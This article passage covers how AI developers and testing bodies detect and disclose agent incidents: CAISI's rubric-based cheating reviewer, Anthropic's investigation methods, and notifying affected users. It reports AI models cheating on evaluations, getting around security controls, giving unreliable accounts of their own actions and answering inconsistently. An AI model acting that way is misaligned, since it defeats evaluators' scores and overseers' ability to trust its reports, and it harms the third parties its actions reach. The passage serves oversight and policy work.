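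CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has built a reviewer of this kind to look for cheating. It gives a model the transcript and a rubric that lists known categories of cheating, with examples of what to include and exclude. An "other" category covers new kinds of cheating, which a rubric based entirely on past cases would miss. A separate flag marks cheating that directly produced a successful solution, so an evaluator can tell where cheating affected the score.

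Anthropic used several methods to explain the incidents it found. It most trusts reading the models' reasoning and asking them follow-up questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting the results. This is a little uncomfortable, given that Anthropic's July account went wrong by relying on what Claude had written. The models also often answered "What's going on?" differently from a direct question about whether they were connected to the real internet. Investigators should ask in several ways and check the answers against what the agent did.

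### Telling the people affected

AISI told GitHub about its agents' activity before publishing its report, and the two worked together to notify the users the agents had contacted. Anthropic says it has now notified everyone affected by its four incidents. Besides describing its own procedures, OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

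Such a requirement would help, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that reporting duties begin only when a company knows about an incident. A developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report. Notification rules would therefore work better alongside a duty to monitor high-risk runs and keep their records. The delay also matters to the victim, who may need its own logs to find out what an agent took or left behind. A victim told in August about a January break-in may have deleted those logs months earlier.
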